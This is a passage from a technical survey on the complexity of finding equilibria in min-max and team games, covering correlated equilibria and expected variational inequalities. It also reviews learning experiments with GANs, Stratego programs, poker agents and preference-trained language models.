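A multilinear f also describes a game between two teams. Each variable in [0, 1] is the mixed strategy of a player with two pure strategies, with the minimiser's players on one team and the maximiser's on the other. Since f is linear in each player's own strategy, the stationary points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

This game has many players, but Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players on each team and with ε inversely polynomial in the size of the game. In their construction, each player has a copy of all the team's variables, and extra payoffs keep the two copies consistent. Each team needs two players because the construction represents a product of two of the team's variables as a product of two players' probabilities. Cubic terms would require three players per team.

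Together with earlier results, this gives the following picture.

| Players on each side | Complexity of finding an equilibrium | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | polynomial time | none |
| 2 or more against 1 | CLS-complete | exponentially small |
| 2 or more against 2 or more | PPAD-complete | inversely polynomial |

The left-or-right game, in which two teammates had to avoid a single opponent, belongs to the middle row. The opponent's payoff is linear in the opponent's mixed strategy, so the game is nonconvex-concave, and an equilibrium with error ε takes time polynomial in 1/ε to compute. Adding a second opponent who cannot coordinate with the first removes this guarantee.

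Both groups also prove hardness for team games in which the payoff is a sum over pairs of players. Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis had proved this for three teams in 2011 but left the two-team case open. It was plausible that two teams would be easy, since two-player zero-sum games are easy and three-player ones are not.

### One variable per player

In all these constructions, the number of variables grows with the size of the hidden problem. In October, Kalavasis and colleagues considered the smallest possible case, in which each player chooses one number from [0, 1]. They proved that finding an approximate fixed point of simultaneous gradient steps is CLS-hard even then. So no algorithm can find one in time polynomial in log(1/ε) and the size of the program for f unless every problem in CLS has a polynomial-time algorithm.

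The hardness comes from the interaction between the players, because a single player with one variable could find a stationary point by bisection. If the slope at the midpoint of an interval is positive, there is a stationary point in the left half, and if it is negative, there is one in the right half, so each query halves the interval.

Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that every deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case to find a point that a gradient step of size 1 moves by less than ε. For ε-approximate first-order stationary points, the bound is of order ε^(−1/3) if the smoothness of f stays constant. The bounds differ because a gradient step moves a player by the smaller of the slope and the distance to the boundary, while first-order stationarity limits their product. If the product is at most ε, the smaller number is at most √ε.

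Each hard function contains a hidden path in the square. Away from the path, f is x − y plus a constant, so the minimiser moves left and the maximiser moves down, towards the corner (0, 0) where the path starts. The path runs only right and up, and the only approximate fixed point is at its end, so an algorithm has to trace the path piece by piece. For the CLS-hardness proof, the paths encode the lines of the discrete problem. The nodes lie on the diagonal in numerical order, so each arrow can run right and then up, and small detours prevent the paths from crossing.

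With only two variables, a grid search finds an approximate fixed point in O(1/ε²) queries. The exponential lower bounds for high dimension therefore do not apply, and the difficulty is in computing many correct digits. It remains open whether the two-variable problem is PPAD-hard.

### Typical games, constant precision and special structure

Bernasconi and Castiglioni prove that some games are hard, and they present this theorem as a more fundamental explanation of why practitioners have trouble training generative adversarial networks. The proof does not establish that explanation, because it does not show that the losses of real networks are among the hard games, and it gives no result about random or typical games.

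The hard games are also enormous. With m = 10 and a circuit of 10 nodes, the February construction uses more than 10³⁵ copies of the variables at each node and an ε below 10⁻⁷⁴, even if ρ were as large as 1. These numbers are polynomial in m and the circuit size, as the theorem requires, but we can infer little from them about games of the size people train.

Hardness theorems, which apply to all algorithms but only to some games, are separate from failures of particular methods. For example, the cycles that Hsieh and colleagues found trap a few algorithms in two-variable games that are otherwise easy.

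None of the PPAD-hardness proofs for min-max problems covers constant precision, because in all of them ε shrinks as the number of variables grows. Bernasconi and Castiglioni leave open whether the problem stays hard when ε and the bounds on f, its gradient and its smoothness are constants and only the dimension grows. This case matters in practice because applications don't need an error as small as 10⁻⁷⁴. The corresponding question for team games with a fixed number of players is open too.

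Special structure can still make a game easy to solve, as the Minty condition, harmonic games and hidden convexity show. The June results show that neither low degree nor few interactions per variable is enough, because quadratic functions with three monomials per variable are hard. A useful condition has to restrict how each player's own variables interact, or limit the number of variables.

### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

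For two-player general-sum games, the evidence of hardness at constant precision rests on the "Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD", a stronger assumption than PPAD ≠ P. If each player has n pure strategies, an algorithm by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta finds an ε-approximate equilibrium in time n^(O(log n)) for any constant ε, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2017) describes a proof that, under this hypothesis, there is some constant ε for which every algorithm needs time at least n^((log n)^(1−o(1))), where o(1) approaches 0 as n grows.

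The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cn) for n variables and some constant c > 0, is false. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm for it that takes time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), up to a polynomial factor, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another algorithm, which an internal Claude model discovered. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) states the slightly better bound 2^(O(n/√log n)) for formulas whose number of conditions is proportional to n.

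The min-max results do not depend on this hypothesis. The query bounds are unconditional, and the PPAD-hardness results rely only on PPAD ≠ P. The new algorithms do not refute that assumption because their running times are still far from polynomial.

Rubinstein's assumption, which is closer to the refuted one, is that solving an end-of-line problem whose circuits have size n takes time 2^(Ω̃(n)), where the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. A formula of size proportional to the number of gates can express the end-of-line problem, so the new algorithms speed it up. But they reduce the exponent only by a factor of about √log n, which is about 4.5 for n = 1,000,000 if we ignore constants. This speedup refutes a lower bound of 2^(cn) in the number of gates, but it does not refute Rubinstein's assumption or undermine the bound for approximate equilibria.

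The surviving assumption does imply that 3-SAT algorithms cannot get much faster. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) discuss a weaker hypothesis, that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−a)) for any constant a > 0. They consider it still plausible and show that lower bounds can be derived from it in the usual way. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in time 2^(n^0.99) would refute both this hypothesis and the one behind Rubinstein's bound.

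## Correlated equilibria and expected variational inequalities

The hardness proofs concern finding a single profile that solves the VI, but a distribution over profiles can be much easier to find. When players in a game with convex losses take gradient steps, the empirical distribution of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, whether or not F is monotone. Expected variational inequalities extend this approach to nonconvex losses and can be solved in polynomial time, but their solutions protect players against fewer kinds of deviation.

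### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria

Suppose a mediator draws a profile x from a joint distribution μ that everyone knows, and privately recommends xᵢ to each player i. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, if for every player i and every function φ from Xᵢ to itself

E fᵢ(x) ≤ E fᵢ(φ(xᵢ), x₋ᵢ),

where E is the average over μ. So no player gains by answering some recommendation with a different strategy. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, which Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial defined in 1978, the inequality has to hold only for constant functions φ. The players then choose between following every recommendation and committing in advance to one fixed strategy. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which μ always draws the same profile.

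In the coordination game, a mediator can toss a coin and tell both players to show whichever side came up. The result is a correlated equilibrium in which the players always match.

A coarse correlated equilibrium can be a poor prediction of what rational players would do. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example based on rock-paper-scissors, in which the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and both lose 6 in a tie. Let μ draw (scissors, paper) and (paper, scissors) with equal probability, so that each player breaks even on average. Against an opponent who follows μ, always choosing rock would also break even, while always choosing paper would lose 3.5 per round on average and always choosing scissors would lose 2.5, because of the ties. So μ is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But in half the rounds a player is told to play paper, and then knows that the opponent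 will play scissors, so that following μ will lose and rock would win.

### Why no-regret play gets there

Let μ be the uniform distribution over the strategy profiles played in any K rounds. Then E fᵢ(x) − E fᵢ(x'ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) is player i's average regret for not having played x'ᵢ in every round. If no player's average regret exceeds ε, no player can gain more than ε by committing to a fixed strategy, so μ is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to error ε.

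Gradient steps keep a player's average regret below DG/√K, where D and G now bound that player's strategy set and gradient. The proof requires the player's loss to be convex in their own strategy but assumes nothing about how the players interact, so the bound holds in every concave game.

To reach a correlated equilibrium, players need low swap regret, meaning they could not have earned much more by consistently replacing each strategy with another. Some learning rules achieve this in finite games.

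### Daskalakis's question about non-concave games

The regret bound fails when a player's loss is not convex. In an interview for *ALT Highlights* (2021), Constantinos Daskalakis said he had turned to such games because deep learning had mostly succeeded in settings with a single agent, and he saw settings with several agents as the next frontier. In 2022 he asked which solution concepts for non-concave games are "meaningful, universal, and tractable", where "universal" means a solution always exists.

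The classical concepts each fail at least one of these tests. Even a coarse correlated equilibrium is intractable to compute. In a game with one player, it must put all its probability on global minimisers of the loss, so finding one means solving a nonconvex minimisation problem. Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues propose requiring only that no player can gain from a limited set of deviations Φ. The table follows their comparison.

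| Concept in non-concave games | Always exists | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | no | NP-hard |
| Mixed Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium | yes | NP-hard |
| First-order stationary point | yes | PPAD-hard |
| Equilibrium against a finite list of deviations | yes | polynomial in 1/ε and the length of the list |
| Equilibrium against certain deviations of length at most δ | yes | polynomial in 1/ε, for errors above order δ² |

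When Φ is a finite list, each deviation φ in it may be any function from strategies to strategies. In each round, the player uses multiplicative weights to assign probabilities to the deviations, based on how well each would have done so far. The player then starts from an arbitrary strategy, applies one randomly drawn deviation after another to get a chain of h strategies, and plays a random member of the chain. Applying one more random deviation would shift the chain by one place and replace only one of its strategies, so with payoffs between 0 and 1 the expected gain is at most 1/h. Multiplicative weights ensures that no single deviation does much better over time than the random mixture.

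With h = √K, the total regret against the list is at most 8√(K(ln|Φ| + ln(1/β))) with probability 1 − β. For 1,000 deviations and β = 0.01, about 7.4 million rounds are enough to bring the average regret down to at most 0.01 with probability 0.99. Each round takes time proportional to √K·|Φ|, so the list cannot be exponentially long.

Infinite sets of deviations are manageable if they contain only short deviations. If the gradient of a player's loss changes at a rate of at most L, the loss differs from its tangent by at most δ²L/2 within a distance δ. The tangent is linear and therefore convex, so regret bounds for convex losses still hold with an extra error of at most δ²L/2 per round.

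One such set contains the moves from x to Π(x − v) for every fixed vector v of length at most δ. Ordinary gradient descent does well against all of them at once, and away from the boundary the reason is simple. The steps add up to the player's total displacement, so

Σₖ gₖ·v = (x₁ − x_K₊₁)·v/η ≤ δD/η,

where gₖ is the player's gradient in round k. If a nudge in some direction would have kept helping, the gradients would already have carried the player that way, and the set has only so much room. With constraints and the best step size, the regret is at most 2G√(δ(δ + D)K) for convex losses. For moves that go a small fraction of the way towards a fixed strategy, gradient descent has a regret of at most 2δG√K. In both cases, the record of play is an equilibrium against these deviations up to error ε + δ²L/2 after about 1/ε² rounds.

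This guarantee can be weak. In the game (x − y)² on the unit square, gradient play can end at (0, 0), where the maximiser would gain 1 by switching to y = 1. But moving y by δ gains only δ², which is exactly the error the theorem permits, since L = 2. A finite list of deviations that includes "always play 1" rules out this outcome, but in high dimensions no short list covers all the moves that might matter.

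Better guarantees are again computationally hard. Cai and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard for both kinds of deviation, even at constant error, when deviations can be as long as the strategy set is wide. A July 2024 version of the paper also proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves an error of order δ^(2+c) for any constant c > 0 when all deviations of length up to δ are allowed. This holds even for a single player on a cube.

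### Expected variational inequalities

Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, apply the same relaxation to the VI itself. Given a set Φ of maps from X to itself, the task is to find a distribution μ over X with

E F(x)·(φ(x) − x) ≥ −ε for every φ in Φ.

If Φ contains only the constant maps, this is the plain expected VI:

E F(x)·(x' − x) ≥ −ε for every x' in X.

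Any solution of the VI, treated as a distribution on one point, also solves the expected VI. The bound for gradient play, Σₖ F(zₖ)·(zₖ − u) ≤ DG√K, which earlier gave the convergence of average play, requires F and X to be bounded but does not require F to be monotone. Dividing it by K shows that the uniform distribution over z₁, …, z_K solves the expected VI with ε = DG/√K, even if the players cycle forever and never come near a solution of the VI.

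In a concave game, a solution of the plain expected VI limits the sum of what the players could gain by committing to fixed strategies, so one player might still gain if another would lose more. To get a coarse correlated equilibrium, it is enough to add the maps that change one player's strategy to a constant and leave the other players' strategies unchanged.

An expected VI has an ε-approximate solution for every ε > 0 if F is bounded and measurable and the maps in Φ share a Lipschitz constant, even if F is discontinuous. For example, on [−1, 1], let F(x) be 1 for x ≥ 0 and −1 for x < 0. Every point violates the VI by at least 1. But the distribution that picks 0 or −t with equal probability, for a small t > 0, gives E F(x)·(x' − x) = −t/2 for every x'. Reducing t makes the error as small as we like, but no distribution has zero error.

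The cost depends on Φ.

| Deviations in Φ | Cost of an ε-approximate solution |
|---|---|
| Constant or linear maps | polynomial in the dimension and log(1/ε) |
| A single quadratic map | PPAD-hard at constant ε, for quadratic F |
| All maps | PPAD-hard at constant ε, even for linear F |

If Φ contains all maps, one of them sends each x to the point that most violates the VI at x. The average violation over μ is then at most ε, so some point in the support of μ solves the VI up to ε. Even when Φ contains only one quadratic map φ, solving the problem can require finding an approximate fixed point of φ. If F(x) = x − φ(x), the condition becomes E‖φ(x) − x‖² ≤ ε, so the support of μ must include such a point.

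For linear maps, Zhang and colleagues adapt an algorithm that Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden developed for correlated equilibria. It runs the ellipsoid method on the set of deviations, searching for a φ that gains at least ε at every x. No such φ exists, because every linear map from X to itself has a fixed point, where deviating gains nothing. For each candidate φ, the algorithm computes a fixed point x and uses the lack of gain there to cut φ from the search. Once the ellipsoid is small enough, some mixture of these fixed points solves the expected VI, and the algorithm can find the weights by solving a problem of moderate size. If a candidate maps some points outside X, the algorithm may cut it for that reason instead. The method also works when the players' constraints are coupled.

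### Duality with the Minty condition

An ordinary VI cannot hold with room to spare, since x' = x always gives 0. An expected VI can. Call μ strict if, for some γ > 0,

E F(x)·(x' − x) ≥ γ for every x' in X.

For example, a single player who minimises −x² over [−1, 1] has F(x) = −2x. If μ picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, the left side is (x' + 1) − (x' − 1) = 2 for every x', so μ is a strict solution. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that for a continuous F on a closed, bounded, convex set, the Minty condition holds exactly when no strict solution exists. They therefore use strict solutions as certificates that the condition fails.

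The quantity E F(x)·(x' − x) is linear in μ and, for fixed μ, in x'. By the minimax theorem,

max over μ of min over x' of E F(x)·(x' − x) = min over x' of max over μ of E F(x)·(x' − x).

On the right, x' is fixed when μ is chosen, so the best μ puts all its probability on one point. The right side is therefore

min over x' of max over x of F(x)·(x' − x).

The left side is positive exactly when a strict solution exists. The right side is at least 0, because taking x = x' gives 0. It equals 0 exactly when some x' satisfies F(x)·(x' − x) ≤ 0 for every x. Reversing the sign gives F(x)·(x − x') ≥ 0, the Minty VI.

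For finite games, the duality means that the Minty condition holds exactly when the sum of the players' regrets is never negative, however they play and however we weight the rounds. In the coordination game, the sum is negative if play follows the mediator's coin.

### A Nash equilibrium or a strict coarse correlated equilibrium

When the extragradient ellipsoid algorithm finds no approximate equilibrium of a game, it returns a strict solution, which guarantees only that the sum of the players' gains from deviating is negative, so one player could still gain. For two-player concave games, Anagnostides and colleagues rule this out by making the weights on the two players part of the problem.

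The unknown is now z = (λ₁, λ₂, λ₁x₁, λ₂x₂), where the weights λ₁ and λ₂ are at least some small α > 0 and add up to one. Let gᵢ = ∇ᵢfᵢ(x)·(xᵢ − x'ᵢ), which by convexity is at least what player i gains by switching to x'ᵢ. The new operator G satisfies

G(z)·(z' − z) = −(λ'₁g₁ + λ'₂g₂).

The comparison point z' thus sets the weights as well as the strategies. If μ is strict with margin γ, then λ'₁E g₁ + λ'₂E g₂ ≤ −γ for every permitted choice of weights. Choose λ'₁ = 1 − α and λ'₂ = α. If gradients have length at most B and strategies lie within a ball of radius R, then g₂ is at least −2BR, so

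(1 − α)E g₁ ≤ −γ + 2αBR.

For γ > 2αBR, player 1 would lose by committing to any fixed strategy. Exchanging the weights proves the same for player 2, so μ gives a strict coarse correlated equilibrium.

Recovering the strategies from z requires dividing by the weights, and the Lipschitz constant of G grows like 1/α². The algorithm therefore treats tiny weights separately. If λ₂ is close to 0 at the centre of the ellipsoid, the algorithm ignores x₂ and computes a best reply x'₂ to x₁ by solving a convex problem. If x₁ is also nearly a best reply to x'₂, the pair is an approximate Nash equilibrium and the search ends. Otherwise, a gradient step for player 1 against x'₂ gives a valid cut, because player 2's weight is too small to invalidate it. When neither weight is tiny, the usual extragradient cut works.

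The algorithm returns either an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium or a coarse correlated equilibrium in which every fixed deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff by at least order ε⁶. It runs in time polynomial in the dimension and log(1/ε). *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated* (2022) had earlier shown that the players' own learning leads to one of the same two outcomes in finite two-player games, in a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε.

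In a convex-concave zero-sum game, the algorithm must return a Nash equilibrium, because the players' regrets can never both be negative. The theorem cannot extend to three players unless PPAD = P. If a two-player game gains a third player whose loss is always 0, it has no strict equilibria, because that player never loses by deviating, and the algorithm would have to find a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

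### Dominated strategies

A strict coarse correlated equilibrium can still consist of bad play. Suppose that each player in the coordination game may also throw away 0.1 units in any round. Both players always do so, and they both show heads in half the rounds and both show tails in the rest. Each earns 0.9 per round, while a player who committed to one fixed strategy would earn at most 0. The equilibrium is therefore strict by a wide margin, yet each player would do better by keeping the money, whatever the other did.

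Learning does not always prevent this. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that in some games, suitably chosen no-regret algorithms approach a coarse correlated equilibrium at a rate of 1/K while every player uses a strictly dominated strategy in every round. The examples include congestion games, where the cost of a resource grows with the number of its users. This also weakens a common argument for the concept, which is that it guarantees good outcomes for the group. In a class of games that Roughgarden identified, the total payoff W satisfies

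F(x)·(x* − x) ≤ −λW(x*) + (1 + ν)W(x) for every x,

where x* maximises W, λ > 0 and ν > −1. Averaging over a solution of the expected VI makes the left side at least 0, so the average of W is at least λ/(1 + ν) times its maximum. The bound is correct, but it applies equally to players who never stop using dominated strategies.

Common learning rules do avoid such play. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) studies mean-based rules, such as multiplicative weights, which rarely use a strategy whose total past payoff is well below another's. If the record of play between two such players converges, the limit contains no strategy that is weakly dominated against what the opponent actually plays. In the example with the wasted money, the total payoff from paying falls another 0.1 behind each round, so these players soon stop paying. *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria*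 (2025) shows that gradient descent also protects against more than fixed deviations, because it minimises a form of regret between ordinary regret and swap regret.

Another remedy is to compute a solution that is stable against more deviations. An expected VI that allows all linear maps as deviations excludes even some correlated equilibria of finite games, and it can still be solved in polynomial time. At such a solution, no player can gain by deviating, even after seeing a fresh sample from the mixed strategy that the mediator drew for another player.

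### The need for a signal

Players who learn by repeated play don't need a mediator, because their shared history coordinates them. In the rock-paper-scissors game that penalizes ties, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to mix evenly, and each then loses 2 per round on average. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes learners whose record of play converges to an even mixture of the six outcomes without a tie. This mixture is a correlated equilibrium in which both players break even on average.

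The players stay coordinated only while they respond to the same history or share some other signal. If each player kept only the frequencies of their own past moves and drew from them independently, ties would return in a third of the rounds, and both would again lose 2 per round. Players likewise need a shared source of randomness to play an equilibrium that an ellipsoid algorithm computes. Pairwise zero-sum games are an exception because the players' average strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which they can play by randomizing independently.

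## Experiments with learning agents and neural networks

Researchers have tried methods designed for monotone games on image generators, board games, poker and language models. The players are neural networks, so the losses are not convex in the weights and the convergence theorems do not apply. The methods often help, but most experiments measure image quality or win rates, and only a few measure how far the players are from equilibrium.

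### Generative adversarial networks

In a Wasserstein generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random noise into images and a discriminator scores each image. The discriminator maximises the average score of real images minus the average score of generated ones, and the generator minimises this difference. The difference is bilinear in the scores and the distribution of generated images, but it is generally neither convex nor concave in the networks' weights.

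*Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) begins with a case that is still bilinear. The data come from a normal distribution with unknown mean v, the generator shifts its noise by θ, and the discriminator scores a point x as w·x. The expected payoff is w·(v − θ), which is the game f = xy in shifted coordinates. In simulations, gradient steps cycled, even with momentum or several discriminator steps per generator step, while optimistic gradient converged to v.

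They then trained convolutional networks on 40,000 DNA sequences of six nucleotides, drawn from a known distribution. They trained 50 models for every optimiser and learning rate and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the generated and true distributions, which is zero only if the two match. The baselines were stochastic gradient steps with and without momentum or adaptive step sizes. When they used the discriminator's loss on held-out data to choose the learning rate and stopping time, optimistic gradient reached a lower divergence than the baselines. At the end of training, an optimistic version of the optimiser Adam did best.

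At an ideal equilibrium, the generator reproduces the true distribution, so this divergence comes closer to measuring equilibrium than most GAN metrics do. But it doesn't measure the discriminator, and the task has only 4,096 possible sequences.

The true distribution of photographs is unknown, so Daskalakis and colleagues used the inception score to evaluate images generated by models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The score is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently and they vary across classes. Optimistic Adam with one discriminator step per generator step scored higher than ordinary Adam with either one or five. The researchers ran the two best settings 35 times each.

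In *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems*, Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues (2018) added an extragradient step to Adam. They first tested it on generating points from 16 clusters arranged in a grid. Over at least 20,000 iterations, the methods without this step oscillated or produced only some of the clusters, and Adam with the step gave the most promising results. They then compared Adam with and without the step on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of faces.

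A simpler change, updating the networks in turn, may explain much of such gains. In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) tested several methods on a random bilinear game with 1,000 variables per player and noisy gradients, tuning the step size for each method. Averaged optimistic gradient and averaged alternating gradient steps did best. According to Jelassi and colleagues, extragradient also performed about as well as alternating updates in Gidel and colleagues' image experiments.

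Jelassi and colleagues therefore combined the two ideas. In their version, one network takes a trial step, the other updates, and then they swap roles. On CIFAR-10, over five runs with the best step size from a grid, their method produced better images in less time than ordinary extragradient. The improvement was clearest in the Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistics of real and generated images.

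Their theorem does little to explain this success, since it covers monotone games where the updating player is chosen at random. Random choice did poorly on CIFAR-10, with an inception score of 6.2, and the cyclic order that worked has no convergence proof even for monotone games. The loss also includes a penalty for the discriminator alone, so the game is not zero-sum.

Jelassi and colleagues measured image quality instead of the total gain from deviating, which they write "does not exist in the non-convex setting". It does exist when the weights are bounded, but computing it requires solving a nonconvex problem for each network.

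Later practitioners used averaging more than extrapolation. Gidel and colleagues note that some successful image generators already used a geometric average of past weights, in which older weights count for less and less. Because this average mostly combines recent, similar versions of one network, it largely avoids the problem of averaging unrelated networks. Many later image generators are diffusion models, which minimise a single loss and involve no game.

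### Measuring exploitability

For two-player zero-sum games, reinforcement learning researchers usually report exploitability, which is half the duality gap. It equals the average payoff of an opponent who knows the players' strategies and plays a best response, taking each role half the time.

Win rates are less informative than measurements of exploitability. If program A beats program B in most games, with roles exchanged equally often, then B is exploitable, because A is one of the opponents it could face. But the result doesn't limit how exploitable A is. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock wins every round against one who always plays scissors, but both are maximally exploitable.

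### DeepNash and Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces and learn the identity of an enemy piece only when it fights. Its game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained a program called DeepNash by having it play against itself, without searching through future moves.

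Its learning rule, Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), adds to each player's loss a penalty of η times the KL divergence from a reference strategy. The players learn until they reach the equilibrium of the penalised game. That equilibrium becomes the next reference, and the process repeats. This is the proximal point method with KL divergence in place of squared distance.

The paper illustrates the rule on matching pennies with η = 0.2, starting from players who both show heads with probability 0.999. After the first round, these probabilities are 0.896 and 0.263. The duality gap falls from about 2 to 1.27 in that round, and solving the next two rounds gives gaps of about 0.28 and 0.05.

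For Stratego, DeepNash replaces the table of probabilities with a neural network and stops each round after a fixed number of training steps, so the convergence proof no longer applies. It won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on an online platform, which placed it third in the rankings. It also played 30 or 800 games against each of eight older programs and won at least 97% of the games in each matchup.

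Perolat and colleagues conclude that the training "empirically demonstrates convergence" to an approximate equilibrium. Their evidence is DeepNash's win rates, which show that its opponents were exploitable. They did not measure DeepNash's own exploitability, and they describe computing a best response during training as intractable in Stratego. The matches also do not show how much R-NaD contributed compared with the network, the amount of training, or the filters that remove unlikely moves and obvious mistakes.

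### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, proposed a simpler rule, magnetic mirror descent. If q(a) is the current value of action a and πₜ is the current strategy, the next strategy π maximises

E q(a) − α·KL(π, ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π, πₜ).

The penalty with weight α pulls the player towards a reference strategy ρ, called the magnet, and the penalty with weight 1/η keeps the step short.

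Their proof treats the game as a VI in the weights of the sequence form, where the penalty makes the operator strongly monotone. If η ≤ α/L², each step reduces the Bregman divergence to the penalised equilibrium by a factor of at least 1 + ηα. With L = 1 and the largest permitted η, a tenfold reduction takes up to about 230 steps for α = 0.1 and 23,000 for α = 0.01.

In most experiments, they applied the rule separately at every decision point, which the theorem does not cover. It still converged to a penalised equilibrium in four small games, the largest with 9,300 positions. To approach an unpenalised equilibrium, they either reduced α over time or let the magnet follow the current strategy. Both versions performed about as well as, or better than, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method for such games, which minimises regret at each decision point. CFR+, a refinement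 of CFR, outperformed both. In a small poker game, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, whereas an earlier regularised method, on which R-NaD builds, had needed 200,000.

They also trained neural networks on two larger board games with hidden moves. These games were too large to compute exploitability exactly, so they trained an opponent against each agent for 10 million steps and measured how well it did. By this measure, magnetic mirror descent was much less exploitable than the two baselines, one of which was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the most common policy gradient method. But a trained opponent may miss the best response, so the true exploitability can be higher. The comparison was also uneven because they tuned α and η for their method and left the baselines at default settings.

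### The re-evaluation of policy gradient methods

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, asked whether PPO had seemed weak only because it had not been tuned enough. They wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in about 30 to 90 seconds for five games, which are Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. Each game has 6 million to 27 million situations that the players can tell apart.

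For each game and algorithm, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each. They then reran the best five with ten new seeds, so that luck in the first stage could not inflate the final results. The two stages took 7,000 runs in total, each 10 million steps long.

| Algorithm | Idea | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, magnetic mirror descent | policy gradient with regularisation | lowest overall, roughly equal |
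| R-NaD | the rule behind DeepNash | close to the best in some cases, usually higher |
| NFSP | best responses to average past play | close to the best in some cases, usually higher |
| PSRO | best responses to equilibrium mixtures of earlier strategies | mostly not competitive |
| ESCHER | CFR with neural networks | not competitive in any game |

The specialised methods therefore had no advantage over well-tuned PPO. The theory was still relevant, because PPO contains both ingredients of magnetic mirror descent. Its entropy bonus pulls the strategy towards uniform play, and its clipping rule limits the size of each update. The settings that work in these games use a stronger entropy bonus than is usual for a single agent, and Rudolph and colleagues took their starting value from the work on magnetic mirror descent. The comparison supports regularised gradient play over more elaborate schemes,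 but it does not support plain gradient steps.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Four of the five games are similar, each of the older families has only one representative, and all the algorithms still seemed to be improving after 10 million steps. The policy gradient methods may also have benefited from the borrowed starting value.

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, gave the first proof that the best iterate of a policy gradient method in self-play approaches a regularised equilibrium in imperfect-information games. The proof does not extend to neural networks in general.

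### Noise from random strategies

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, identified a noise problem that single-agent training mostly avoids. PPO estimates the value of an action from what happens afterwards in sampled play, so randomness in later actions makes the estimate noisy. A single agent's strategy usually becomes less random as it learns, but an equilibrium strategy often has to stay random, so the noise persists.

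If the first player in matching pennies shows heads and the second tosses a fair coin, the first player's expected payoff is 0, but every sampled game returns +1 or −1. Instead of using these sampled returns, Fan and Farina train a network to estimate the value of every action and average the estimates over the second player's probabilities. If the estimates are accurate, the result is 0 every time.

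On three of the games from the re-evaluation, with five seeds per method, their algorithm had more than 15% lower exploitability than tuned baselines, including PPO variants and magnetic mirror descent, but needed about 5% more computation. They point out that neither their method nor PPO has a general convergence theorem for neural networks.

For larger games, they report only results against other programs. In dou dizhu, a card game in which two players form a team against a third, their program gained 0.152 per game against the previous best program over 100,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.004. In two-player no-limit poker, it won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand against a strong program over a million hands, but they do not consider this a decisive win. As in the left-or-right game, even an exact equilibrium of dou dizhu could be a poor one for the team.

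*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego. Its training starts with strong regularisation and large updates and reduces both together, in line with the condition η ≤ α/L². Training cost a few thousand dollars, compared with millions for earlier industrial efforts. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1.

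The match had some features of an exploitability test. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned more for every win or draw. He found no reliable weakness, but one person's search over 20 games cannot rule one out. Ataraxos also searches ahead before each move, so the match does not isolate the effect of the learning rule.

### Language models trained on preferences

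Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual method fits a score to each response and trains the model to produce responses with high scores. Scores cannot represent cyclic preferences, which can arise when different people value different things. In 2023, Rémi Munos and coauthors proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats the task as a game instead.

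Fix a prompt, and let P(y, y') be the probability that a person prefers response y to y', so that P(y, y') + P(y', y) = 1. If two models give response y with probabilities π(y) and π'(y), the first model's payoff is its chance of being preferred:

Σ π(y) π'(y') P(y, y'), summed over all pairs of responses.

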